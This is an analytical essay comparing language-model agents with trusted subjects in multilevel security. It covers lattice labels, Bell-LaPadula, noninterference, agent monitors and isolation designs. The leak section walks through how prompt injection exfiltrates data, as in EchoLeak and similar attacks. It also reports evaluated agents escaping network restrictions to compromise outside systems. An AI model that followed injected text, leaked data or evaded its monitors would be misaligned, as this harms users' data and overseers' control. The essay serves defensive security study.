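# Language-model agents as trusted subjects: what multilevel security and cross-domain guards teach

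## Security levels, exempt programs and agents with mixed data

Multilevel security is the branch of computer security that deals with systems that hold information of several degrees of secrecy and serve people who differ in what they may see. The US military paid for most of the early work. In October 1967 a task force of the Defense Science Board began to study how to protect classified files on computers that many people shared through remote terminals. By the time the Department of Defense (1985) issued its revised criteria for rating secure computers, known as the Orange Book, the field had a mathematical model and a settled vocabulary. All of this work aims to prevent information from flowing from a more secret place to a less secret one.

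An organisation that kept to this aim without exception could hardly function. Somebody has to turn a Top Secret report into a Secret summary, or tell a contractor without a clearance when to deliver fuel. Designers therefore exempted a few programs, called trusted subjects, from the rule and relied on them not to misuse the exemption. A language-model agent, a program in which an AI model reads text and then acts through other software, often does similar work. It reads private files, outside mail and web pages together, then writes to several of those places.

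### Levels, categories and labels

The US government marks documents with one of four levels, which from lowest to highest are Unclassified, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. A person's clearance gives the highest level that person may read. Levels alone are too coarse, because someone who needs one project's Secret papers should not be able to read every other project's. So a label also includes categories, one for each project or subject. A security label is a pair (L, K), where L is the level and K is a set of categories, and a clearance has the same form.

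One label dominates another when it is at least as high in level and includes all of the other's categories:

(L₁, K₁) ≥ (L₂, K₂) exactly when L₁ ≥ L₂ and K₁ ⊇ K₂.

*Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) gives an example with two categories, A and B. The label (Top Secret, {A}) dominates (Secret, {A}) but not (Secret, {B}), because its category set lacks B. The label (Secret, {B}) doesn't dominate (Top Secret, {A}) either, because Secret is the lower level. The order on labels is therefore partial, meaning that some pairs of labels can't be ranked.

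When a program combines data from two sources, the result takes the lowest label that dominates both, with the higher of the two levels and the union of their categories. For example, Top Secret data in category A and Secret data in category B combine to (Top Secret, {A, B}). The same rule works without military levels, so a personnel report drawn from salary and medical records needs a label with both categories. A set of labels in which every pair has a least label above it and a greatest label below it is called a lattice, which explains Sandhu's title. Four levels and eight categories allow 4 × 2⁸ = 1,024 labels, but the military scheme of that size that Sandhu reproduces used only 21.

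### The two Bell-LaPadula rules

Labels do nothing until a system acts on them. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, set out a general mathematical model of a computer system with precise notions of "security" and "compromise", and the model that grew out of that report still carries their names. It divides the system into subjects and objects. A subject is an active program running on behalf of one user; an object is a passive container of data, such as a file. In Sandhu's notation, λ(s) is the label of subject s and λ(o) the label of object o. The model then has two rules:

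- Simple security property (no reading up): s may read o only if λ(s) ≥ λ(o).
- Star-property (no writing down): s may write to o only if λ(s) ≤ λ(o).

With the four levels and no categories, the rules permit the following.

| Subject runs at | Unclassified file | Confidential file | Secret file | Top Secret file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top Secret | read | read | read | read, write |
| Secret | read | read | read, write | write |
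| Confidential | read | read, write | write | write |
| Unclassified | read, write | write | write | write |

Here, "write" means adding to a file without reading it, so a Confidential program can write to a Secret file. Both rules are only minimum conditions for access, so a file's owner can still refuse someone whose clearance is high enough.

The first rule needs little defence. The second is less obvious, but an example from Sandhu shows why it is needed. Tom owns a private file and lets Dick read it, but not Harry. Dick is loyal to Tom, but he uses a text editor that Harry wrote. While Dick works, a hidden function in the editor copies Tom's file into a new file and gives Harry permission to read the copy. Dick is allowed to take each of these steps himself, so ordinary file permissions do not stop the editor from taking them. Engineers call such a program a Trojan horse.

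Now suppose Tom and Dick have Secret clearances, Harry has none, and Tom's file is Secret. If Dick runs the editor at Secret, the star-property requires any copy to be Secret or higher, so Harry cannot open it. If Dick runs the editor at Unclassified, it cannot read Tom's file. The protection holds even though nobody has examined the editor. Sandhu explains that without knowing what a program does, one has to assume that anything it reads may flow into anything it writes.

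The organisation does not suspect people in this way. A user with a Secret clearance may write an Unclassified letter, because the organisation relies on that user to leave the secrets out. To write it on the computer, the user logs in at Unclassified, in a session that has no access to Secret files. The security model does not cover what the user remembers from those files.

### Trusted subjects and what a system relies on

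Together, the two rules require that if a subject s reads object a and writes object b, then λ(a) ≤ λ(s) ≤ λ(b), so b must be at least as secret as a. A program that writes Secret summaries of Top Secret reports has to break this condition. The Orange Book therefore applies the star-property only to untrusted subjects and exempts trusted ones.

The exception can't be built into the lattice by giving the summarising program its own label between the two levels. Sandhu explains that the order on labels is transitive, so if information may flow from high to the program and from the program to low, it may also flow directly from high to low, bypassing the program. Designers usually handle such paths as exceptions outside the lattice. The need also arose outside the military. When Steven Lipner drew up a lattice for a conventional data-processing department, he had to let its system-control programs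 write down.

In computer security, a component is "trusted" if its failure can break the security policy, whether or not anyone has good reason to be confident in it. This causes a lot of confusion because "trusted" is a compliment in ordinary speech. A component is "trustworthy" if there is evidence to justify confidence in it, such as analysis, tests or proofs. For example, a sloppy program that is exempt from the star-property is trusted but untrustworthy.

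The trusted computing base, or TCB, is everything whose failure can break the policy, including hardware, software and any trusted subject. Its core is ideally a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every access by a subject to an object. The Orange Book takes this idea from a 1972 study by James Anderson's company for the US Air Force. A reference monitor has to be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass and small enough for analysts to test completely. The last requirement is the hardest to meet, and the Orange Book allows for systems whose TCB is too large or complex to meet it in full. It also warns that confidence in a TCB becomes harder to reach as its code grows.

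Many organisations avoid mixing levels inside one machine by giving each level its own network, usually called a security domain. In NIST's glossary entry *security domain*, the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), which sets rules for classified US government systems, defines the term as a domain with one security policy under a single administering authority. A longer CNSS wording adds that the domain operates at a single security level. The Orange Book uses "domain" differently, for the set of objects that one subject can reach. In a company, levels matter less than ownership, and a domain can be any group of data with its own readers and owner, such as the board's papers or one client's files.

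When two domains are connected, the more secret one is called the high side and the other the low side. A guard is a device that passes only approved data between them, and the current official term for it is a cross-domain solution. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 8540.01* (2015) defines a transfer cross-domain solution as one that enforces security policy on data moving between systems in different domains.

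### Integrity

Secrecy is only half of what can go wrong. Under the plain star-property an Unclassified program may write into a Secret file, and so may ruin it. Some systems therefore let subjects write only at their own level. Ken Biba proposed a more general remedy in the 1970s: a second label for integrity, meaning how far one can rely on the source of the data. Write ω for this label, with reliable data at the top. Biba's strict rules turn the other two upside down:

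- s may read o only if ω(s) ≤ ω(o).
- s may write to o only if ω(s) ≥ ω(o).

Integrity rules bar a program that handles reliable records from taking in unreliable data, and bar a program that has taken in unreliable data from altering reliable records. Secrecy rules bar secret data from flowing to lower levels. A system can apply both sets of rules at once by giving everything two labels, and Sandhu notes that several operating systems, databases and network products for the military did so.

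### A tool-using agent

A language model by itself only takes in text and produces more text. Developers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in an ordinary program that assembles the model's context, which is all the text the model receives when it produces its next output. The context typically holds the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, and any documents and messages the agent has opened so far. The model outputs either an answer or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "open this file" or "send this text to this address". The program carries out the call, adds the result to the context and runs the model again, repeating this until the task is done. The part of the agent that picks the next tool call is the planner. In the simplest and most common design, the planner is the same model that reads the documents.

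Many agents also have a memory, which consists of notes that the agent saves in one session and loads into the context of a later one. In the older vocabulary of multilevel security, the running agent is a subject, while files, mailboxes and the memory are objects. The memory can leak secrets, because a secret that the agent saves in one session can appear in a message it sends in a later one, when the original file is no longer in the context.

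A reference monitor can sit between the agent and its tools and check each call, but it cannot determine which parts of the context shaped the call. In *Seven Security Challenges in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2025) discuss this difficulty for agents that belong to different organisations. They write that a model's internal representations entangle its inputs, so data loses any distinct tag of its source once the model has processed it. They cite earlier work for this and run no experiment of their own. But the Bell-LaPadula rules never depended on inspecting a program's internals, and the cautious assumption about Dick's text editor applies unchanged to a language model: everything in the context may flow into every later tool call.

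The context also mixes instructions with data. Markers in the text show the model which part comes from the developer and which from a web page, and training teaches it to give them different weight, but nothing in the mechanism forces it to. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing text in an email or web page that the agent will read, and the model follows the text as if it were an instruction. This has the same effect as a Trojan horse, which the Orange Book describes as a program that exploits the legitimate authorisations of the process that invoked it. Prompt injection is much easier to deliver, because the attacker only has to send a message, whereas Harry had to write an editor and get Dick to use it.

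### The office assistant

Suppose a manufacturing firm gives its managers an office assistant of this kind, with tools to open company files, read the mailbox and send mail. A supplier emails to ask when the firm needs a shipment of parts, and a manager tells the assistant to reply. The answer depends on the opening date of a new production line, which is in a confidential board memo. The same memo includes the board's plan to replace this supplier next year.

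Two secrecy levels are enough here. The memo is High, and the supplier's email is Low. The reply is also Low because the supplier will read it. The assistant can open the memo only if its label λ(s) ≥ High, and it can send the reply only if λ(s) ≤ Low. No label satisfies both conditions, and adding levels in between would not help. At High, the assistant can read everything but cannot send the supplier anything, while at Low it can write to the supplier but cannot open the memo to find the date.

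A supplier who learns the delivery date, which comes from the memo, also learns roughly when the new line will open. Releasing the date may be harmless, but someone has to decide to release it while withholding the plan to change suppliers. Deliberately lowering a secrecy label is called declassification, and the two rules don't allow an ordinary subject to do it.

The integrity rules restrict the assistant further. The supplier's email comes from outside the firm and could contain an injected instruction, for example to attach recent board papers to the reply. Once the assistant has read the email, Biba's rules bar it from writing to anything the firm relies on, such as its order records. Under both sets of rules, an assistant that has read the memo and the email may write only to places that are High in secrecy and low in integrity, in effect a file that is closed to outsiders and that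 the firm's staff should not rely on.

A human secretary can do this job without violating the model, because the star-property does not apply to people. An assistant that takes over the job in effect takes over the exemption too, although it is still a program that reads whatever strangers send it. In most offices nobody grants the exemption, because the computers don't enforce the star-property. Nothing prevents the assistant from writing to a lower security level, and the firm still relies on it.

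The military and its contractors spent decades on programs in this position. They wrote down what such a program might do, built guards to contain it, tested the results, and in many cases gave up. The question is which of their designs and tests would work for the office assistant and which of their failures it is likely to repeat.

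## What a trusted subject may do and what must be proved about it

Early designers of secure operating systems hoped to put everything that security depended on into one small program, the security kernel. The kernel would enforce the two Bell-LaPadula rules on all other software, so nobody would have to examine the rest. *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (Rushby, 1981) uses the example of a line-printer spooler to show why this plan ran into trouble. A spooler manages the queue for a shared printer. When a user prints a document, the system saves a copy called a spool file, and the spooler later reads the copy, prints it and deletes it.

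### Why the spooler needed an exemption

On a machine that holds all four levels, the spooler must run at Top Secret because it has to read spool files of every level. Neither of the obvious ways to label those files works.

1. They can make every spool file Top Secret. The spooler may then read and delete the files, but a user logged in at Confidential cannot look at their own spool file, even to see how far the job has got.
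2. They can give each spool file its owner's level. Users can then follow their jobs, and the spooler can still read every file, because reading down is allowed. But deleting a Confidential file counts as writing to it, and a Top Secret subject may not write there. Used spool files pile up.

The kernel forbids the deletion because a Confidential program can see whether a file still exists. A Trojan horse in the spooler could therefore leak a secret to that program one bit at a time by deleting some files promptly and others late.

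Designers usually took the second option and let the spooler break the star-property. Many other programs needed the same exemption. The Kernelized Secure Operating System (KSOS) had trusted processes for printing, for backing up and restoring files, and for part of its network connection. The ACCAT Guard, which passed messages between a secret system and a less secret one, ran on the same kernel, and its designers had to bypass the kernel's main rule to send anything to the less secret system.

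Bell added the exemption to the theory in a 1974 revision of the model. The star-property is meant to prevent subjects from copying secret data into less secret objects, and Bell observed that some subjects can be relied on never to do this. Bell defined a subset S′ of the set S of all subjects, containing the untrustworthy ones. A state satisfies the star-property relative to S′ if every subject in S′ obeys it. The property places no condition on the remaining subjects, which are the trusted ones.

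The mathematics works for any choice of S′. Only the introduction to the revision restricts the choice, by allowing a subject to be exempt "only if it is demonstrated" that it will not cause the kind of compromise the star-property prevents. The model contains no method for demonstrating this. *A Survey of Formal Models for Computer Security* (Landwehr, 1981) made this objection and added that the model could handle downgrading and the removal of secrets from documents only through trusted processes. Designers had to either obey the model and lose useful functions or rely heavily on programs that the model barely covered.

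Rushby concluded that once a system has trusted processes, the kernel alone no longer determines whether the system is secure, so an analyst has to verify the kernel and those processes together. But no formal model of the time specified what such a proof should establish. Rushby wanted designers to derive each component's requirements from its function. A secure print service, for example, must print the correct classification on each job's header page, keep one job's pages out of another, and never feed one user's input back to a different user. The star-property implies none of these requirements, but because a print service does only one thing, an analyst can still write them down and check them.

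### How wide an exemption is

Full exemption gives most programs more than they need. Williams (1992), in *A Guide to Understanding Security Modeling in Trusted Systems*, describes a finer scheme in which each subject has two labels. The first, which we can write max(s), is the highest level that subject s may read. The second, min(s), is the lowest level to which it may write. The two rules become:

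- s may read o only if max(s) ≥ λ(o).
- s may write to o only if λ(o) ≥ min(s).

If the two labels are equal, these are the ordinary Bell-LaPadula rules. If max(s) is above min(s), the subject can move information down within that range, and Williams calls it partially trusted. Bell's *Concerning "Modeling" of Computer Security* also requires the subject's own security level to dominate max(s), so that an exemption to write down can't become a way to read up. The GEMSOS operating system gave every process such a pair of labels.

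We can measure the width of a range by counting the downward flows it allows, which are the pairs of levels where the subject can read the higher and write to the lower. A range of k consecutive levels allows k(k − 1)/2 such flows.

| Lowest level written | Highest level read | Downward flows opened | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | Secret | none | 0 |
| Confidential | Secret | Secret to Confidential | 1 |
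| Unclassified | Secret | Secret to Confidential, Secret to Unclassified, Confidential to Unclassified | 3 |
| Unclassified | Top Secret | every downward pair | 6 |

An attacker who takes over a program with the Confidential-to-Secret range cannot use it to read Top Secret files or write to Unclassified ones. If the program had the full range, the attacker could publish everything on the machine. A range can also cover categories. A subject with max(s) = (Secret, {A, B}) and min(s) = (Secret, {A}) can take information out of category B, but it can't take anything out of A or lower anything below Secret.

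Ranges still give only coarse control. The spooler needs the full range, with all six flows, although all it has to do at the lower levels is delete files. A range also doesn't limit how much information a subject moves within it or which facts the subject picks. The office assistant in the supplier example has only two levels, so its range allows a single flow, from High to Low, but that flow can carry both the delivery date and the plan to replace the supplier. To narrow the range, the firm would have to put dates and purchasing plans in separate categories and keep the assistant from reading the plans. In the example, one memo contains both, so someone would have to split it first.

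Some systems attach exemptions to programs by name. In the Army Secure Operating System, every process obeyed the star-property unless it held an attribute called "security_star_exemption". A process got the attribute only if the builders had marked it as eligible when they generated the system and its parent process also passed the attribute on. Most processes could never have it, and those that could ran with it only when they needed it. Similarly, the multilevel policy in SELinux, the access control layer in many Linux systems, has an attribute named mlsfilewrite that lets chosen types of process write to files regardless of level. The Army system's double condition is worth copying for an agent that starts helper programs or other agents, because a planner under an attacker's influence could not create an exempt process just by requesting one.

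Williams also warns that exemptions change the policy. If the security model leaves out what the exempt subjects do, nobody can determine the system's real policy from the model, and proofs about the model lose some of their value. The remedy is to state separately what each exempt subject must not do, which can usually be a much weaker statement than a full description of correct behaviour.

### Proving that nothing goes around the exempt program

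The Bell-LaPadula rules govern reads and writes of labelled objects, but information can escape by other means. Landwehr reports an example in which the system's replies to refused requests carried information down even though both rules were satisfied. In 1982 Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed a definition of security based only on what users can observe. It compares the system's outputs for any sequence of inputs with its outputs when the high users' inputs are deleted from that sequence. If low users see the same outputs both times, the high users cannot have told them anything.

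In symbols, let α be a sequence of inputs, purge(α) the same sequence without the high inputs, and out(α) what low users see after α. The system has the property of noninterference if

out(α) = out(purge(α)) for every α.

A system with a declassifier fails this test by design, because the declassifier is there to make what low users see depend on high data. Haigh and Young developed a version of the test for such systems in the 1980s, called intransitive noninterference, and Rushby revised it in 1992. The policy lists the direct flows it permits, here from High to the declassifier D and from D to Low. Those two flows together don't permit High to send to Low directly. The purge now keeps a high input if D acts after it and before Low looks.

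| Order of events | What the purge deletes | What Low may learn |
|---|---|---|
| High writes a memo, Low looks | the memo | nothing about the memo |
| High writes a memo, D acts, Low looks | nothing | anything about the memo that D passes on |
| D acts, High writes a memo, Low looks | the memo | the effect of D's action, but nothing about the memo |

A proof of intransitive noninterference is useful because it rules out any path in the model by which High could affect Low without D, such as a forgotten temporary file or a revealing error message. But it does not limit what D releases. A declassifier that sends the supplier only the delivery date and one that sends the entire memo both satisfy the property, because the definition permits Low to learn anything once D has acted.

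Rushby's 1981 paper had already described a device with this structure, which sits between a computer and a network and encrypts outgoing data. A "red" component handles readable data from the computer, and a "black" component handles the network side. Most traffic between them passes through an encryption unit, but they also need to exchange unencrypted packet headers, which travel over a bypass. The red software was too large and complex to verify, so the designers put a small program called a censor in the bypass to check that whatever passes looks like legitimate protocol traffic. The security argument must show that the encryption unit and the bypass are the only paths between red and black, and it must show from the censor's own code that the censor does its job.

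Researchers have begun to prove results of this kind for agents. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) defines a small programming language for agent programs and splits each label into an integrity part and a confidentiality part. The language includes an operation for endorsement, the deliberate raising of an integrity label. The paper proves that endorsement weakens noninterference for integrity but leaves it intact for confidentiality. The corresponding result for declassification is that it weakens noninterference for confidentiality but leaves it intact for integrity. For the office assistant, a decision to release the delivery date would not also give a supplier's email the authority to alter order records. The theorem does not establish whether the firm ought to release the date.

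### System Z

A correct proof can still establish the wrong thing. In June 1986 John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory presented an imaginary computer called System Z to an online forum on computer security. System Z starts in a secure state and has only one kind of action. When a subject requests any type of access to an object, the system lowers every subject and object to the lowest level, records that the access is permitted and grants it.

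System Z is useless for keeping secrets, but it meets the Bell-LaPadula definition of a secure system because that definition checks states one at a time. After the first request everything has the same level, so nobody is reading up or writing down. McLean explains in *Reasoning About Security Models* that the model's Basic Security Theorem doesn't help. According to the theorem, a system that starts secure and moves only between secure states remains secure. This follows by induction and would hold even if "secure" meant something absurd.

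Bell replied that the model was never presented as capturing everything people mean by security, and that designers who want to exclude System Z can add the principle of tranquility, which forbids changing the level of an object in use. McLean had anticipated this reply, noting that the main statement of the model does not include tranquility, that one of the model's example rules violates it, and that a system that never allowed such changes would be too restrictive to use.

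McLean proposed instead to define secure actions as well as secure states. Under this definition, one action may not both change a level and grant an access, which excludes System Z. But a system would still meet the definition if it lowered every file's level in one step, while no file was open, and granted access in the next. McLean and Bell nearly agree on the practical point that a proof is only as good as its definition of security, and that someone has to check that definition against what the organisation wants.

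An agent could easily have the same flaw as System Z. Suppose the office assistant has a tool that marks documents as shareable, and a monitor checks that it never sends an unshareable document to an outsider. If an injected instruction causes the assistant to mark the board memo as shareable and then send it to an outsider, every message satisfies the rule and the log shows no violation. A useful proof would have to cover the relabelling tool, which is the trusted subject here.

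### What an agent would have to be

According to the old literature, a trusted subject should be small, have a specification, be open to analysis and resist hostile input. A well-written spooler can meet all four requirements, but a language model has trouble meeting any of them.

The simplest issue is size. The code that runs a model may be short, but the model's behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights, which no analyst can read through like a program.

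The specification is a harder problem, because a better model would not supply one. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, points out that nobody has a formal specification of which actions an agent should take after which histories. Users give instructions in ordinary language, the instructions change as the task develops, and no formal policy language defines "sensitive" in a rule like "do not share sensitive data". *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) suggests a partial workaround. Its machine-checked definitions place the agent and a reference agent under the same monitor, starting in the same state, and describe both by the resulting inputs, reads and tool calls. An analyst can then compare the agent with the reference, though somebody still has to design a reference that behaves as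 the user would want.

Without a specification, analysts have nothing to check a model's behavior against. Testers can still measure how often the model does something plainly wrong, which is useful, but they can only sample the possible inputs because there are far too many to test them all.

The spooler and the agent differ most in how hostile input affects them. The text of a print job cannot control what the spooler does next unless the spooler has a programming error, which a programmer can fix. An agent has to let the text it reads affect its actions, or it could not answer the supplier's email. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) argues that training cannot remove this weakness. Its theorem concerns systems that put trusted instructions and untrusted text into one stream and tell them apart only by content. The paper concludes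 that for any such system, some text has a non-zero probability of making the model treat data as a command.

The theorem's proof is only a sketch, and its main step is the assertion that an attacker can always find text on the wrong side of a learned boundary. "Non-zero" could also mean one in a trillion. Developers can reserve special markers that outside text cannot produce, which reliably show the model where each passage came from. But the paper's definition of proper separation also requires that data never be able to trigger an operation reserved for commands. Markers don't meet that condition, because the model can read a marker correctly and follow the text anyway. So training has not produced the kind of guarantee a verified spooler offers, though the theorem doesn't prove that it never could.

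### Whether the model can belong to the trusted base

Researchers disagree about what to do with a component like this, partly because the word "trusted" is ambiguous. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, lists the model's weights and standing instructions as part of the trusted computing base, but also calls the model an untrusted code generator whose output needs validation. Both can be right. The weights need protection because someone who tampers with them can change everything the agent does, but even a model that nobody has tampered with can produce a harmful tool call. The substantive question is which parts of the security policy should depend on the model's good behaviour.

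Many recent designs aim to keep the model out of the trusted base. *Kairos* (2026) puts the model, its tools, its memory and any processes it starts inside an isolated environment, and assumes that all of them may be hostile. It trusts only the isolation layer, a monitor and the host computer. Every effect that leaves the environment goes through the monitor. No effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and a refused effect never becomes visible outside. *APPA* (2026) also leaves the model out of the trusted base. The model can affect how well the agent does its task but "cannot manufacture authorization".

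The best argument for this approach is that the guarantee doesn't depend on the model. A firm can replace the model without repeating the security analysis, and it doesn't need to know whether a bad action came from an injection, a mistake or the model's own goals. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds that when someone removes a permission from an explicit policy, everything the policy already forbade stays forbidden, provided the enforcement is correct and doesn't change.

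One objection is that a capable enough model will break out. The same position paper discusses an incident in which agents under internal evaluation at OpenAI, with some of the model's own safeguards switched off, used a shared package service to get round network restrictions and went on to compromise systems at the AI company Hugging Face. The paper replies that the monitor never covered every path, because the service could make outside requests on the agents' behalf. That diagnosis is fair, but it also shows that covering every path takes a lot of work when the isolated program is actively looking for one left uncovered.

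A second objection seems more serious for the office assistant. The guarantees in *Kairos* hold whatever the monitor decides. Like intransitive noninterference, they establish that nothing bypasses the monitor, but not that the monitor lets the right things out. A rule that permits mail to the supplier allows the plan to go out with the date, and a rule that forbids mail based on the memo blocks the date too. Bhattarai and Vu accept this limit in their own design, where a user with permission to send email can still send a harmful one.

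Someone or something must judge the content, and whatever does so becomes part of the trusted base. In *APPA*, the base includes the registered programs that clean or validate data and the outside authorities that grant permission. In *Agent libOS* (2026), it includes the Python interpreter, the storage system, the host operating system and the human operator who accepts a release. Landwehr's question of how to establish that a process may be trusted applies to each of these.

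One compromise is to let the model make narrow decisions and leave the rest to ordinary code. *Parallax* (2026) sends most proposed actions through fixed rules and reserves a language model, with a limited budget, for cases that need judgement in context. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) lets a model propose what to release, but the proposal has no authority until trusted code has put it into a standard form, checked it and issued a value of a narrow type for one named destination. Permitted types include a time interval, a file path within a project and a choice from a short list. The paper does not allow a long explanation in ordinary language as a release.

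This is a much tighter limit than a range of levels, and we can calculate it. If the assistant may send the supplier a single date within the next year, it chooses among 365 values, so one reply carries at most log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits, which is too few for the text of the board memo. But a model under an attacker's control could still reveal whether the firm plans to replace the supplier, since that takes only one bit and the model could send it by choosing an even or odd day. The firm also relies on the model to pick the right date from the memo, because the code can check that a date is valid but not that it is correct. The model is therefore still trusted under the definition of the trusted computing base, but for a few bits instead of everything in its context.

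The case weakens when the model judges free text. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* objects that such a judge has no precise contract for anyone to verify. The judge can also fall to the same kind of attack as the model it supervises, because a model that reads the supplier's email to judge a reply also reads the attacker's text. The paper cites work in which attacks tailored to each component got past both the model and its guard.

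The remaining option, for which there is a reasonable case, is to train the model until it is dependable enough to hold the exemption. Training has substantially reduced successful attacks, as the position paper concedes, while outside controls take engineering effort and block legitimate work. The office assistant's decision also depends on meaning. The model can recognise that a delivery date is harmless and a plan to drop the supplier is not, a distinction that no label on the memo can express. Organisations already trust people without proofs. In Landwehr's account of military practice, a clearance rests on a background investigation and is backed by legal penalties.

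The comparison with people is the most persuasive part of this case, but it fails in two ways. Penalties have little effect on a model. Also, an attacker trying to fool a particular secretary gets only a few attempts before the secretary becomes suspicious, whereas an attacker with access to the same model can test thousands of messages in private and send the one that works to every firm that uses it. A low average failure rate is therefore weak protection against someone searching for the failures. That risk may be acceptable for a firm whose assistant only arranges deliveries, but a firm whose assistant can read board papers would do better to have the model find the date and ordinary code send only that date to the supplier.

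## How agents with mixed data have leaked

Commercial assistants already have the exemption that designers once reserved for examined programs. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software, reads a user's files and chats as well as mail from strangers, and over 10,000 businesses had adopted it by mid-2024. Copilot and similar products have leaked data, or could have, for three reasons. An outsider's text can steer the agent, the agent can misjudge what a recipient is allowed to know, and the surrounding product can fail to apply the data's existing labels.

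### Outside text that steers the agent

A program is called a confused deputy when an outsider gets it to misuse permissions that the outsider lacks. Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with a story about a compiler on a shared commercial computer. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and also the billing records. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user named the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the bills. The compiler had permission to change that file even though the user did not, and it had no way to determine whether each write should rely on its own authority or the user's.

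Unlike the text editor in the Trojan horse example, Hardy's compiler contained no malicious code. It acted for two parties and used one party's permissions to carry out the other's request. An agent that reads mail can make the same mistake, because it can open files at the firm that the sender of an email cannot.

The best-documented case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Copilot (CVE-2025-32711) that Aim Labs, a research team at Aim Security, reported to Microsoft in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack in *EchoLeak*. An outsider sends an employee an email containing instructions worded as if for a human reader. When the employee later asks Copilot a question about work, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents, follows the instructions and puts confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software loads the image automatically,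 without a click, and that request sends the details to the attacker.

The attack could expose anything Copilot could read for that employee. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* lists email, stored files, Teams chats and internal SharePoint documents. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim Labs published it on 11 June. Microsoft reported no evidence that anyone had used it to steal data.

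Microsoft had three safeguards. A classifier looked for injected instructions, a filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and the browser blocked images from unapproved addresses. The email got past the classifier because it resembled office correspondence. The filter missed an unusual way of writing a link, and an approved Microsoft service fetched the image on the attacker's behalf. None of the safeguards tracked where the information in the answer had come from, which is what the Bell-LaPadula rules are about. Copilot wrote its answer only for the employee, who was allowed to see everything in it. The information moved to a lower level later, when the software displayed the answer.

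Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production system, although they report that only the researchers are known to have used it. The software developer Willison (2025) saw it as an extended variant of an attack already found in a dozen products. The office assistant has the combination of three things that Willison looks for: access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out.

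More Copilot flaws followed. In June 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, which The Next Web described as a chain of three bugs that could expose mail, calendar entries and indexed files after one click on a genuine Microsoft link. On 3 December 2026 the EchoLeak team, by then part of Cato Networks, published three further attacks that needed no click, which Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, presents as a sequel. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* and Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, give the routes and dates:

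| How the data left | Date of Microsoft's fix |
|---|---|
| Copilot's code interpreter sent it to an outside server, although Microsoft's documentation stated that the interpreter's environment blocked outgoing traffic | 17 September 2026 |
| Copilot saved a file containing a link, which Microsoft's background processes later opened, even after the chat had ended | 11 November 2026 |
| Copilot put it in an image address, and Microsoft's Bing service fetched the image | 15 November 2026 |

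Cato knows of no customer who lost data this way. But Microsoft's injection defences failed against all three attacks, more than a year after the EchoLeak fix. Faisal points out that each route depended on a useful feature. A designer who enforced the star-property only on Copilot's own tool calls would have missed the background process that opens saved files.

Copilot is not unusual in this. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, describe eleven attacks on agent products. Nine could take data out, and the other two let an attacker run commands. Four of them show how much the source of the instructions and the exposed data can vary:

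| Product | Where the instructions were | What the attack exposed | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT app for macOS | a document or website | all the user's later conversations, because the instructions stayed in the app's memory | OpenAI added a check on the addresses ChatGPT may contact |
| Devin, a coding agent | a website | the agent's whole file system | the paper proposes limits that only someone outside the agent's environment can change |
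| Cursor, a code editor | a ticket in a project tracker | passwords and cloud credentials | the paper proposes access only to the current project's files |
| Claude Code, a coding agent | a file of code | secret access keys | the paper proposes restricting network commands to approved destinations |

The Cursor attack worked only if the developer had switched off confirmation of tool calls. In Claude Code, Anthropic required approval for many commands that could contact outside servers, but mistakenly exempted one. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses the same eleven attacks and finds that all eleven involved a failure to control information flow and six involved excessive permissions. The cases illustrate a variety of faults, so these counts don't estimate how common each fault is, but they do suggest that tighter permissions alone would fail to prevent many leaks.

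### Answers that reach the wrong person

An agent can also leak information without an attacker. Suppose the supplier's email is honest, and the assistant replies that the firm needs the parts by 3 March because a new production line opens on the 10th. The assistant has added a helpful reason but misjudged what the supplier is allowed to know.

Leaks like this probably seldom become public, since there is no software flaw to report and the firm may never notice. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) covers one story that did spread, a video about Copilot revealing planned layoffs. The video was a joke, but the security experts in the article still consider the risk real. Copilot shows employees only what they already have permission to see, but that can be far too much. A badly protected layoffs plan may sit unread for years because nobody thinks to look in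 its folder, whereas an assistant searches every folder its user can open. This breaks no access rule, so to avoid the leak the assistant would have to withhold information that its user is permitted to see.

The risk grows when several people share one agent. Bhattarai and Vu describe a hypothetical research group whose agent saves useful methods in a common store. One member runs crystallography experiments, and the agent records that member's preferred methods and settings. When a colleague later asks what the group is working on, the agent summarises the store and reveals the first member's unpublished work.

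Experiments have reproduced a simpler form of this. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes MemLeak, a study with synthetic users, which traced leaks between users to a shared memory that returned one person's entries when another made a request. Giving each user a separate store could block that path, as could filtering the search by each entry's recorded owner or checking who owns each result. Ordinary code can do all three, provided every entry has one clear owner. The crystallography example is harder because the agent has turned one member's work into advice for the whole group.

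Ownership matters for accounts as well as facts. *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) studies how an agent's record of who owns a credential affects its misuse of one user's account on another's behalf. Separate stores also wouldn't prevent every lapse within a single user's data. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) notes that an agent in a long conversation may repeat personal details from earlier when they are irrelevant. This is harmless in a private chat but could do harm in an email the agent drafts to someone else.

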